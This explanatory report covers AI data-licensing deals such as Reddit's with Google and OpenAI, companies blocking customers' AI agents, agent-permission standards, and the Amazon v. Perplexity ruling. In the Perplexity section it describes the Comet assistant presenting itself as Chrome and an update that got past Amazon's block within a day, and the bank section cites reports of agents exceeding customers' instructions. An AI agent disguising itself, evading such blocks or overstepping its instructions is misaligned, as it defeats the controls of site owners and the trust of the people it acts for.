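Reddit's conversations are hard to replace, and Reddit sells access to them by contract rather than by the page. In a licensing deal, an AI company pays a negotiated fee for defined rights to a platform's data, usually for several years. Google and OpenAI have both signed such deals with Reddit, and press estimates put their combined payments at about $130 million a year.

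### What a contract can grant

Google reportedly pays Reddit $60 million a year. At two cents a page, that would buy three billion pages, or about 95 pages a second crawled all year. A licence can replace the crawling with a feed. Google gets Reddit's posts in real time, according to *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025). An agent checking whether Lisbon's airport trains are running this evening needs posts from the past hour, which a weekly crawl would miss.

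A contract can also set limits on how the buyer uses the text afterwards, including whether it may train models on it. Payment by the page can't enforce such limits, but under a contract the seller can audit the buyer, stop the feed or sue for breach. Training needs clear permission more than most uses do, because a developer can't easily remove a page from a finished model.

Showing the text to users is a separate right. An AI company has a fairly strong argument that it may repeat a fact from an article without permission, but showing several paragraphs looks much more like republishing them. The contract can limit the length of excerpts and require a link to the source.

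A license can also allow caching, which means keeping a copy to answer later questions. A licensee can update its copy when something changes, while a company that pays per fetch pays again every time it rereads a page. Platforms often want conditions on caching, such as a duty to delete posts that their authors have deleted.

A licence also lowers the risk of a lawsuit, provided the buyer keeps to the contract. In June 2025, Reddit sued Anthropic, which had no licence, alleging that the company had scraped the site more than 100,000 times after saying it had stopped. The protection covers only what the seller has the right to license. If a Reddit user pastes a newspaper article into a post, the newspaper can still object to Google's use of it.

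A licence does not make the data accurate. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, once produced a pizza recipe with glue in it, which CJR cites as an example of what happens when AI systems take in Reddit's jokes.

### What Reddit has earned

Reddit disclosed its first large licences in February 2024, when it filed to go public. 404 Media reported from the filing that the contracts would bring in at least $203 million over two to three years, and Reuters put Google's fee at $60 million a year. OpenAI signed in May 2024, and CJR puts its fee at around $70 million a year. Robison (2024), in *Reddit's reported $60 million data deal with Google may be the answer*, suggested that such money might make Reddit profitable.

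Reddit doesn't report licensing revenue separately. It includes the fees in "other revenue", along with smaller items such as Premium subscriptions. The figures below are therefore upper limits on licensing revenue, though probably close ones, since PPC Land describes the category as primarily data licensing. They come from the annual report that Reddit (2026) filed in February and from coverage of its later results.

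| Period | Other revenue | Change on a year earlier | Share of all revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $15.2 million | | 1.9% |
| 2024 | $114.7 million | +653% | 8.8% |
| 2025 | $140.0 million | +22% | 6.4% |
| Second quarter 2026 | $43 million | +24% | 5.3% |
| Third quarter 2026 | $48 million | +35% | 5.4% |

Licensing grew rapidly in 2024 and then slowed. Reddit's finance chief reported in the company's *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that advertising revenue had grown 74% in a year, while other revenue, which includes data licensing, had grown only 7%. Flat fees would produce that pattern, since the buyer pays the same however much data it uses.

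Licensing still matters more to Reddit than its share of revenue suggests, because selling a copy of data the company already holds costs very little. Reddit made a net profit of about $530 million in 2025, and licensing could have supplied up to a quarter of that, before tax and legal bills.

Reddit's annual report also indicates when its contracts end, although it doesn't name the buyers. At the end of 2025, Reddit expected $143.7 million from contracts that run longer than a year, mostly licences. It expected $118.9 million of that in 2026 and $24.8 million in 2027, so most of its licences must end by early 2027 unless the buyers renew.

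Google's contract with Reddit probably runs for three years, because a two-year contract from early 2024 would have expired in early 2026, and journalists were still reporting in July on whether Reddit would extend it. Three years at $60 million is $180 million, most of the $203 million. If OpenAI also signed for three years, its contract would run until May 2027 and bring in about $26 million that year, close to the figure Reddit gave. These are guesses from round numbers. The two reported fees add up to more than the $118.9 million due in 2026, so at least one of them is probably a little high.

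Reddit's other revenue reached $48 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026). The contracts on the books at the end of 2025 would bring in about $30 million a quarter. The remaining $18 million or so must have come from subscriptions, shorter contracts, licences signed since then, or fees that vary with use. Reddit had announced no new licence with a large AI company that would account for it.

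### Will Google renew?

Reddit began negotiating for something better than a flat fee well before the contract was due to end. In September 2025, according to CJR, Bloomberg reported that Reddit wanted Google to encourage Google users to contribute to Reddit's forums. Reddit also wanted "dynamic" pricing, under which it would earn more as its posts became more important to AI answers.

A flat fee hurts the seller when AI search is growing. Suppose Google's answers drew on Reddit 500 million times a month (an invented number). At $5 million a month, Google would pay one cent per use. If use grew to two billion times a month, Google would pay a quarter of a cent per use and Reddit would earn nothing extra. Reddit had reason to expect growth, since the analytics firm Profound found that Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity cited Reddit more than any other site between August 2024 and June 2025.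 *Reddit, AI, and the Era of Data Silos* (ykevinzhang, 2026) describes the web's choice as one between payment for each crawl and an "all-you-can-eat" licence. Reddit's request falls somewhere between the two.

On 22 July 2026, several outlets reported that Reddit might let its AI deal with Google lapse. International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026) gives lost traffic as the reason, because people who read Google's summary often don't go on to visit Reddit. Reddit's shares fell by as much as 9% that day.

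Eight days later Reddit published its results and announced no new licences. Huffman told investors that data licensing was "an expanding marketplace" beyond Google and OpenAI, but declined to comment on the status of any agreement. The shares fell 21% on 31 July, then their worst day since the 2024 listing. Bloomberg attributed the fall to the lack of deals in a report carried by The Straits Times, *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026), though analysts on the call also pressed Huffman about US user growth and Google's search traffic.

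That is a very large fall for a company that gets about 95% of its revenue from advertising. Google's $60 million is about 2% of Reddit's revenue over the last four quarters, so investors were presumably hoping for much bigger contracts. The shares fell another 29% on 30 October because of the loss of search visitors and a weak sales forecast, according to Slashdot's *Google's AI Overviews Lowered Reddit's Traffic. Its Stock Dropped 29%* (2026).

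As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have announced a renewal or an end to the contract. If the three-year estimate is right, the contract has only weeks left.

### Money or visitors

Reddit is negotiating for visitors as much as for fees. Its chief operating officer, Jen Wong, told Bloomberg that the company was considering how a deal could bring in new users, and executives want chatbots to name Reddit as the source and send people there. On the day of the July results, Huffman said that people "don't want a summary of reddit, they want reddit" (Bell, 2026, *Reddit's CEO sure seems frustrated with Google's AI overviews*).

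Reddit reported $847 million in advertising revenue for the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $3.4 billion a year. Logged-in and app users account for more than 80% of what it earns from its audience, so logged-out website visitors bring in less than $680 million a year. If AI summaries cost Reddit a tenth of those earnings, it could lose up to $68 million a year, which is more than Google pays it.

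Reddit's referrals from search fell by more than a million a week on average in October, according to EconoTimes' *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further* (2026). Reddit warned that its daily users, about 130 million, could fall by a low double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter if this continued. Reddit's CEO, Steve Huffman, attributed the fall mainly to Google's AI Overviews and its chatbot-style search, AI Mode, but he also mentioned that Google now ranks machine-translated pages lower. Reddit hasn't said how much of the fall each one caused.

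The licence doesn't account for all of that loss, because Google doesn't need one to summarize pages that Googlebot can already read. If Reddit ended the contract, Google would lose the live feed and the permission to train, but its search results could probably stay much the same. If Reddit blocked Googlebot, it would lose most of its remaining search visitors, and newspapers face the same problem. Traffic from Google to Business Insider fell 85% between June 2025 and June 2026, and traffic to CNN fell 25%, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures that International Business Times repeats. Google maintains that its AI features help publishers grow their audiences.

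Reddit's stronger threat is to put its posts behind a login. It plans to test a login-only version of the site in at least one foreign market before the end of the year. The aims include keeping AI companies from scraping the site and improving ad targeting (Vargas, 2026, *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*). If Reddit required a login for the whole site, a licence would become the only authorized way to get its posts in bulk, and Reddit could ask for more money. It would also risk losing some of its revenue from visitors without accounts, which is at most $680 million, or about eleven times Google's yearly fee. Some of those visitors would sign up, and the test should give Reddit an idea of how many.

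### Yelp and the newspapers

In July 2026, OpenAI licensed content from Yelp, which publishes customer reviews of local businesses. Reviews are more useful than most news archives to an agent that has to pick a plumber or book a table. MediaPost's *OpenAI Licenses Content From Yelp, Looks To Be Building Ad Network* (2026) connects the deal to advertising. OpenAI doesn't run an ad network, but some in the industry believe it is preparing one that would depend on live data and users' intentions. Yelp earns most of its money from local advertisers, so it may have licensed its reviews to a future competitor.

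News publishers have been signing similar contracts since 2023. News Corp's May 2024 contract with OpenAI is worth more than $250 million over five years in cash and credits, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns. In May 2025 the New York Times Company licensed its articles to Amazon. The contract lets Amazon train its models on the text and show summaries and short excerpts in products such as its Alexa assistant. The *Journal* later reported that Amazon pays $20 million to $25 million a year. The Times was already suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, and the Amazon contract helps it argue that a market for such licences exists.

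Other contracts cover less. The *Washington Post* agreed in April 2025 to let ChatGPT show summaries, quotations and links to its articles. That November, the magazine publisher People Inc. joined Microsoft's content marketplace in a deal under which Microsoft pays for what it uses. At least one large AI company therefore accepts the principle of paying for use, which is close to what Reddit has asked Google for.

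| Seller | Buyer | Signed or announced | Reported price | Main rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Google | Early 2024 | $60 million a year, probably for three years | Live posts, training |
| Reddit | OpenAI | May 2024 | About $70 million a year | Live posts, use in ChatGPT |
| News Corp | OpenAI | May 2024 | Over $250 million in five years, partly credits | Display in answers, product improvement |
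| *Washington Post* | OpenAI | April 2025 | Not disclosed | Summaries, quotations and links |
| New York Times Company | Amazon | May 2025 | $20–25 million a year | Summaries, excerpts, training |
| People Inc. | Microsoft | November 2025 | Varies with use | Use in Microsoft's AI products |
| Yelp | OpenAI | July 2026 | Not known | Yelp content |

The prices come mostly from journalists' sources, and the contracts differ too much to compare exactly, but Google reportedly pays Reddit more than twice what Amazon pays the Times. The difference fits the finding by Mobius and colleagues that many outlets carry the same news facts. It may also just reflect that Google, with its search engine, has more use for fresh text than Amazon does.

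Sellers may also hope that a licence will make them more visible, and CJR links Reddit's prominence in AI answers to its deals. But Reddit's readership began to climb before it signed either contract. It rose from 132 million in August 2023 to 346 million in April 2024, which CJR attributes to a change in how Google ranks forums. Reddit may have won the contracts because it was already prominent.

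### Who has no deal

Every seller in the table is a large company with lawyers and a well-known name. For a small site, negotiating a contract would often cost more than the contract would bring in. Crawler traffic is public for HardwareLuxx, a German technology site much larger than most websites. At two cents a page, OpenAI would owe it about $50,000 a year for crawling, which might justify a few days of a lawyer's time. Anthropic would owe it under $3,400 a year.

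Collective licensing through RSL is meant to solve this problem, and Reddit backs it despite having its own contracts. But when CJR reported on RSL in October 2025, no major AI company had committed to honouring it.

Reddit's own users have no deal either. They wrote the posts, and the licence fees go to Reddit.

The list of buyers is even shorter. Reddit publishes no price for commercial use of its API, and an independent developer could not afford a flat fee like Google's. A fee of $60 million a year comes to six cents per user for a company with a billion users and $6,000 per user for one with 10,000. Reddit would surely charge a start-up less, if it wanted the start-up as a customer at all, but each negotiation takes Reddit time, which is a reason to prefer a few large buyers.

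A small developer without a Reddit licence can rent a model from a company that has one. The developer's agent then gets Reddit's posts only in the form that company's contract with Reddit allows it to pass on, and loses them if the contract lapses.

Some organizations that never wanted to buy access also lose it. In August 2025, Reddit barred the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, a non-profit service that saves copies of web pages for free, from most of its site because AI companies were able to scrape the archived copies. People who use the Wayback Machine to check what a deleted or edited thread once contained can no longer count on finding a copy.

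## Why do shops, airlines and banks turn away agents their own customers sent?

A licence covers what an AI company may do with a platform's text. It does little for a person who wants an agent to buy a pushchair, change a flight or check a bank balance, because the agent has to use that person's own account. Letting the agent in would usually bring the company a sale or save it a phone call, but in autumn 2026 several very large companies refused such agents.

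Much of this was a reaction to Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched on 8 September. To buy something, Muse opens a web browser on its own cloud computer, finds the item and pays with a card number generated for that one purchase, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*. It asks its user before it spends money or sends an email.

### Who refused, and who has confirmed it

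Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta declined. By 20 September Amazon had blocked the agent, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Shoppers who send Muse to Amazon get an automatic message about unauthorised access (Kitson 2026, *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*). Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*.

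The banks followed in October. On the 13th, Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, told investors that letting in any outside agent would be "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". A spokesperson told Hong (2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*) that the bank turns away agents it catches using customers' login details. On the 15th, Rick Wurster, chief executive of the broker Charles Schwab, said that Schwab was doing the same (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*).

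United Airlines announced on 11 November that it was banning agents from booking flights for travellers (CBS News, *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*). Delta told TechCrunch that it has no integration for booking through other companies' agents, but it didn't confirm whether it deliberately blocks any of them (Parvez's November article, as summarised by the Ukrainian news site Internetua).

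| Company | What it turns away | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Muse | Amazon confirmed the block and gave reasons |
| JPMorgan Chase | Agents that sign in as the customer | Chief executive confirmed it |
| Charles Schwab | Agents that sign in as the customer | Chief executive confirmed it |
| Citigroup, Bank of America | Similar limits | *Financial Times* report |
| United Airlines | Agents that book flights | Company announcement |
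| Delta | Possibly agents that book flights | Unconfirmed |
| eBay | Unauthorised agents that buy for users | Written into its rules |
| Walmart | Muse, at some points | Walmart calls it a side effect of bot checks |
| Zillow | Some agents it means to allow | Zillow admits the mistake |

### Blocked by accident

Muse got stuck on Walmart's site even though Walmart is one of Meta's partners. The site sometimes asks visitors to confirm that they are human, which can interrupt an automated purchase. Walmart said it had not designed those checks to keep Muse out, which is easy to believe because a few weeks later it helped Meta launch a standard for letting agents in.

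Muse's browser runs in the cloud, so ordinary bot checks can easily misclassify it as a scraper. Similarly, the anti-scraping defences of Zillow, the American property site, sometimes block agents that the company allows. People who use a VPN, a service that sends many customers' traffic through shared addresses, also face bot-check puzzles when the shared traffic looks automated.

Customers usually can't tell an accidental block from a deliberate one, because in both cases the agent meets a puzzle or an error page and stops. Complaints that a site "blocks Muse" are therefore weak evidence of a policy, which is a good reason to leave Delta in the unconfirmed row. A company could also keep agents out on purpose by leaving its bot checks strict, without announcing it.

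### Passwords and mistaken transfers

JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, gave the most specific security argument. He said on the October call that some agents use shared login details and read information off the screen to move money, and he called this unsafe.

Under this method, the customer gives the agent their banking password, and the agent signs in as the customer, reads the balance from the page and clicks the transfer button. The password opens everything in the account, so the customer can't let the agent see balances without also letting it make payments. Reading a page is less reliable than receiving the data directly, since a redesign could lead the agent to mistake one figure for another. A second company now holds the password too, which gives thieves another place to steal it from.

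Open banking avoids most of this. The customer agrees to share particular data, and the bank passes it to a licensed go-between through an official channel. JPMorgan says it supports such sharing. Muse's finance feature already works this way, fetching balances, transactions, investments and mortgage details through the financial technology company Plaid. So a Chase customer can probably still ask Muse how much they spent on food last month, but can't have it sign in and pay the gas bill. Meta declined to tell Hong whether Muse could keep offering financial help if more banks tightened their rules.

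If an agent makes a mistaken transfer, the customer may well bear the loss. Barnum warned that people who hand over their login details could be liable for what the agent does. Similarly, under American rules on electronic payments, a customer who gives another person access to an account is generally liable for that person's transfers until the customer tells the bank to stop them. It is much less clear how these rules apply to software agents. If customers do bear the loss, a bank that blocks agents is protecting them more than itself, though it also avoids having to deal with their complaints.

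The evidence that agents misbehave in bank accounts is thin. According to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026), the news site Axios reported that some agents appeared to have gone beyond customers' instructions, but Reuters could not immediately verify this. Hong also cites a Cloud Security Alliance note about criminals who used three open-source agents to breach at least 27 organisations and steal more than 600,000 card records from two of them. Those criminals were not customers, so a ban on customers' agents would not have stopped them.

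Only Schwab has published counts of login attempts by agents. Wurster said it sees a particular agent try to log in 30, 40 or 50 times a week, and he concluded that few clients want to hand their finances to an agent. This is plausible, but Schwab can only count the agents it recognises, and an agent that controls the client's own browser at home looks much like the client.

Schwab also shows how far the security argument goes. It lets AI models connect through a route where it controls the sign-in, and clients trade that way in growing numbers, but it does not let the models move money. Its connection to Claude for financial advisers is read-only. Two other firms have drawn the line elsewhere:

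- Scalable Capital, a German bank, has let customers trade through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok since August. The customer has to approve each trade, and the assistant can't make payments or withdrawals.
- Robinhood, an American broker, announced in May that outside agents could trade shares and make card purchases without the customer approving each one.

These firms all face roughly the same risks. Their choices suggest that security is a good reason to refuse shared passwords and limit payments, but not to refuse agents entirely.

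United's ban on bookings by AI agents is harder to judge. An agent needs the traveller's personal and payment details to book, and the airline worries that the agent could expose them or buy something by mistake, according to Delaware Public Media's *United Airlines bans AI bots from booking flights* (2026). A wrong ticket costs more than a wrong grocery order and is often harder to undo. United also believes agent bookings may break US Department of Transportation and Federal Aviation Administration rules, according to Campbell's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* (2026). But if a rule requires the traveller to read or confirm something, the agent could pause and ask the traveller to do so, which would satisfy the rule without a ban.

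Amazon has the weakest argument for blocking agents over payments, because Muse asks before it spends and a customer can return a purchase such as a pushchair. Privacy is a better objection, since an agent that signs in to a shopping account can see past orders and home addresses, and Meta runs Muse. Meta and Amazon compete for advertising, and a record of what people search for and buy on Amazon would be very useful to Meta. Amazon would therefore have reason to guard that record even if Muse were perfectly secure.

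### What a shop loses when software does the shopping

Amazon has become an advertising giant partly because many people begin their product searches there. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* uses this to explain why Amazon earlier disallowed two of OpenAI's bots in its robots.txt file. Sellers pay to show their products to people who are browsing. They have little reason to pay to show them to an agent, and none if the agent has already chosen the product elsewhere.

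A shop also learns less from an agent than from a person. It can use a person's searches, comparisons and abandoned baskets to recommend products and target advertisements, but an agent may do all its comparing in a chat window and visit the shop only to place an order.

Some of these companies also offer agents of their own. Amazon's Buy for Me feature lets its customers buy other brands' products on those brands' own sites, yet Amazon refuses Meta's software and is suing the AI company Perplexity over a browser that shops for its users. Schwab introduced an AI assistant called Charley in late September, the same month that fear of Muse caused its shares to fall more than 6% in a single session. Wurster presents Charley as one of Schwab's approved ways to use AI.

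A company that turns away an agent also turns away the customer who sent it, unless that customer comes back and does the task themselves.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people each send an agent to buy a $100 pushchair. A large shop earns $15 on each sale, plus $5 from advertising when a person does the shopping. If the shop admits agents and 60 of them buy from it, it makes $900. If it blocks them, it makes $20 from each customer who buys there in person instead, so blocking earns more if over 45 of the 100 do so.

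Amazon can probably expect shoppers to visit its site themselves if it blocks their agents, because so many people already start there. A small pushchair shop can't, because most of the people agents would send have never heard of it. The shop also has no advertising revenue to protect, so it breaks even on blocking only if as many people visit on their own as agents would have sent. A bank loses little in the short run by blocking agents. It already holds its customers' money, and very few of them will move it because an agent couldn't log in.

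The share of customers who come back after their agent is turned away will fall if people get used to agents. EMARKETER thinks Amazon is right to refuse agents for now, since few people shop through them, but that it will eventually have to let them in. Otherwise Walmart, Target and others that work with AI companies could take the sales.

### The companies that opened

Shopify runs online shops for merchants and earns most of its money from their subscriptions and sales, so it has little reason to care whether a person or an agent places the order. It has put its merchants' products into ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, according to Agile Brand Guide's *Shopify Launches ‘Agentic Storefronts’ to Enable Direct Commerce*. Its checkout tools let compatible browser agents change order details and submit the order once the buyer confirms. If the purchase needs an identity check, the buyer takes over.

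Muse can also pay at shops that have made no arrangement with Meta. Stripe, the payments company, says Muse can check out directly at more than a million businesses that accept its Link wallet. For other shops, Link issues a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. The card limits what a faulty agent can spend, so it protects the customer more than an ordinary card number would. It doesn't help if the shop blocks Muse before checkout.

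Letting agents in has not guaranteed sales. From November 2025 Walmart offered about 200,000 products through OpenAI's Instant Checkout, which let people buy without leaving ChatGPT. According to eCommerce Fastlane's *Stripe Sessions 2026*, 1.18% of shoppers completed a purchase, about a third of the rate when ChatGPT sent them to Walmart's own site. Some of the gap may arise because people who follow a link to a shop are often readier to buy. Walmart's Daniel Danker called the experience "unsatisfying" and said shoppers feared getting five separate boxes. OpenAI closed Instant Checkout on 4 March 2026. Amazon probably gave up very little by staying out of it. OpenAI has since turned to Visa, which announced in June that it would bring its payment network to OpenAI's products.

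### Standards for agents with permission

Several groups are writing shared rules for agents that buy things. They cover different parts of a purchase, and some overlap.

| Standard | Main backers | What it covers | First published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | OpenAI, Stripe | Shopping and payment | September 2025 |
| Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) | Visa | Proving which agent is calling | October 2025 |
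| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Shopify, Google | Finding products and buying them | January 2026 |
| Personal Agent Protocol (Poppy) | Meta, Sierra | What the customer lets the agent do | October 2026 |
| PACT | Decagon | The same question of consent as Poppy | October 2026 |

UCP has broad support, including from Walmart, Target, Etsy, Visa and Mastercard. In its comparison *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026), the independent tracker poppy.md expects some of these standards to merge or fade.

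Poppy addresses the autumn's blocks most directly. Sierra sells AI customer service, and its partner Meta badly needs companies to admit Muse. According to the Personal Agent Protocol site, a company today either blocks an agent or lets it do anything its user can, while companies work harder to detect agents and agents work harder to avoid detection.

Poppy lets a business give agents partial access instead of blocking them or admitting them fully. A hotel could let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the guest has signed in, and require the guest's approval for a booking. The hotel publishes a small file at a fixed address on its site, listing what agents may ask to do and how to reach its APIs or its own customer service agent. An agent reads the file and sends its user to the hotel's sign-in page. The guest signs in there, so the agent never sees the password, and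 chooses whether the agent may view the account, change it or both. The permission lasts until the guest or the hotel cancels it. If the agent needs to click through web pages, its browser joins the same session, and the hotel can apply the same limits on each page.

This would remove Barnum's main objection, but Poppy also lets a company accept the customer's email and password from the agent. Companies can still refuse agents.

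Adoption looks slower in practice than the published claims suggest. Park (2026), in *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개*, a post on a Korean developer forum, reports that version 1.0 came out on 13 November with more than 100 "design partners" and that Muse now looks for a Poppy file first on every site it visits. Every Shopify shop is supposed to publish a file automatically. When Park checked three of those shops on 17 November, all had files written for version 0.4, which an agent built only for 1.0 can't read. Mercury, a financial company that Sierra lists as a live user, also had a version 0.4 file.

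Mercury's customers can have an agent check balances, sort spending and request transfers, but Mercury sends a transfer only after it passes the account's usual approval rules. Turkish Airlines lets agents look up fares and retrieve a booking. Frequent flyers can also have an agent search for an upgrade, which they approve before paying. The airline is still working on letting travellers complete a purchase inside the conversation. Synchrony, a lender that Sierra also lists, is only exploring what an agent might do.

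Version 1.0 does not yet include signed approvals or payments tied to a particular approval. Unless a shop asks the customer directly, it has to trust the agent's report that the customer agreed to the purchase. For a company that worries about unintended purchases, as United does, proof of the customer's approval is probably the most important missing feature.

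## Can a site lawfully refuse an agent that its own user sent?

In the United States, a shop may generally block an agent even when a paying customer sent it. No general rule obliges Amazon to serve Muse, although competition law can limit what a dominant company may shut out. The legal question is harder when an agent gets past the block by looking like an ordinary browser, and the site has to persuade a judge to stop the agent's maker.

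Amazon tried to refuse Perplexity's AI agent, but on 4 August 2026 it lost its main argument in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), this was the first federal appeals ruling on how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US law against unauthorized access to computers, applies to AI agents.

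### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser that runs on the user's own computer, much like Chrome. What sets it apart is an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Suppose a user asks it to find a pushchair on Amazon. Judge Milan D. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, describes a process that works roughly like this:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon, and Amazon sends it to the user's computer.
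2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers work out the next move and send back an instruction, such as which product to open.
4. The browser follows the instruction, and Amazon receives another request from the user's computer.

When Perplexity's Assistant acts for a customer, Amazon sees the customer's login and what looks like an ordinary browser. Amazon's Conditions of Use require agents to identify themselves, and *Demand to Cease and Desist*, by Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba (2025), complained that Perplexity's browser, Comet, was presenting itself as Chrome. Perplexity could have identified the Assistant in its user-agent string, but Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that it declined to. It had an obvious reason, since Amazon would have used the string to block the Assistant.

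Amazon found another way to recognise Comet and put up a barrier on 19 August 2025. Within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got past it, according to Amazon's complaint as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the Assistant's string.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law. It argued that a trespass is still unlawful when the intruder uses "code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity had already called Amazon's legal threats bullying, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

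### An order that never took effect

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order meant to hold until trial, in what she had called a close decision. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and from creating Amazon accounts for that purpose, and ordered it to destroy the data it had collected there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*.

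Chesney gave Perplexity a week to seek help from the appeals court. The Ninth Circuit paused the order just before it was due to take effect on 17 March (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)). Three judges heard the appeal in June and cancelled the injunction in August.

To get a preliminary injunction, a company has to show that it will probably win at trial. The August ruling is therefore a prediction about Amazon's case based on the evidence so far, not a final verdict.

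### Who entered Amazon's computers?

Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, that it obtained information by doing so, and that the loss came to at least $5,000 within a year. Chesney had counted the hours Amazon's staff spent building tools to block Comet as part of the loss. The appeals judges didn't consider the loss, because they decided Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers at all.

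1. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation. The Assistant is neither, however advanced it is, so it is a tool.
2. Since a tool can't break this law, the question is whether Perplexity used the tool to access Amazon's computers.
3. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court took access to mean entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a file or database.
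4. The user's browser entered Amazon's system. Perplexity's servers exchanged messages only with the user's computer.
5. On this evidence, then, the user accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

The screenshots didn't change the result, even though they carried information from customers' private accounts to Perplexity. Amazon had already sent each page to a customer who was entitled to see it, and the copy came from that customer's computer. The judges held that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not, by themselves, count as entering Amazon's servers. The transfer could still matter under privacy law, which this case didn't involve.

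Perplexity had compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address at the checkout without Apple accessing Amazon. Amazon's best reply was that Perplexity's servers choose which pages the Assistant opens, whereas Safari doesn't choose where to go. The judges agreed that the Assistant does more than passively collect data, but not that this meant Perplexity itself had accessed Amazon.

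The opinion doesn't say how much control would be enough. A user who watches the Assistant compare three pushchairs is fairly clearly the one doing the shopping. The opinion gives little guidance on users who delegate much more, such as one who tells an agent in January to keep the house stocked with nappies and doesn't look at it again until June.

### Why the Facebook precedent didn't save Amazon

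Amazon relied heavily on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the same court decided in 2016. Power ran a site that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks. During a promotion, it caused messages to go out inside Facebook on behalf of users who had agreed to share the offer. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop, Power continued, and the court held Power liable under the CFAA. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the rule before August was that a platform could revoke another company's access even when the user had consented.

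Amazon's case looks very similar, since its customers consented and Perplexity continued after Amazon told it to stop. But the August panel pointed out that the judges in 2016 had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and focused on whether it had permission. Those judges' description of the facts also implied that Power itself reached Facebook's servers.

ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) describes a shift from asking whether Perplexity had authorization to asking whose technology accessed the site. The older rule therefore still applies to companies that do enter a platform's computers. Kieran McCarthy wrote in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, that some people had hoped the court would revoke *Power Ventures* outright, but it did not.

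The judges also used the rule of lenity, under which courts read a truly ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The rule applies even though Amazon's suit is civil, because the same words in the CFAA also define a crime and must mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases.

Amazon's reading could also have made its own customers criminals. If Perplexity broke the law by shopping for them, a prosecutor could accuse them of conspiring with Perplexity or helping it. The judges doubted that Congress intended this for people who use a browser feature. This argument is persuasive, and it probably mattered to the judges as much as the technical one, because a dispute about servers and screenshots can easily be decided for either side.

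Digital rights groups welcomed the ruling. The EFF, a campaign group whose account of Comet's design the judges quoted at length, said large companies too often use the CFAA to bully makers of helpful tools. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University called the ruling a win for independent journalism and research. Researchers sometimes study a platform by asking volunteers to install software that records what the platform shows them, and a broad reading of "access" could have made that legally risky.

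### What the judges left open

Smith wrote that the opinion doesn't establish a new legal regime for AI agents. It covers only what "access" means for the Assistant as described in the evidence. On other facts, a company might control its agent so closely that the company itself is accessing the site. The judges didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as trespass. They added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms of service its users accept.

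Courts in other parts of the country don't have to follow the ruling. JPMorgan Chase, which also blocks customers' agents, is based in New York, which is under a different appeals court.

Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak, which matters for any site seeking an injunction. Its witnesses said the Assistant might not pick the best price or delivery method, which the judges found too abstract. The security evidence didn't persuade them either. Only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. A bank that could show an agent sending money to the wrong account would have much stronger evidence of harm, but it would still have to show that the agent's maker had accessed its computers.

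### Back to the contract

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling weakened site owners' ability to set terms for AI agents (MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026)). Amazon called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" in its petition, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

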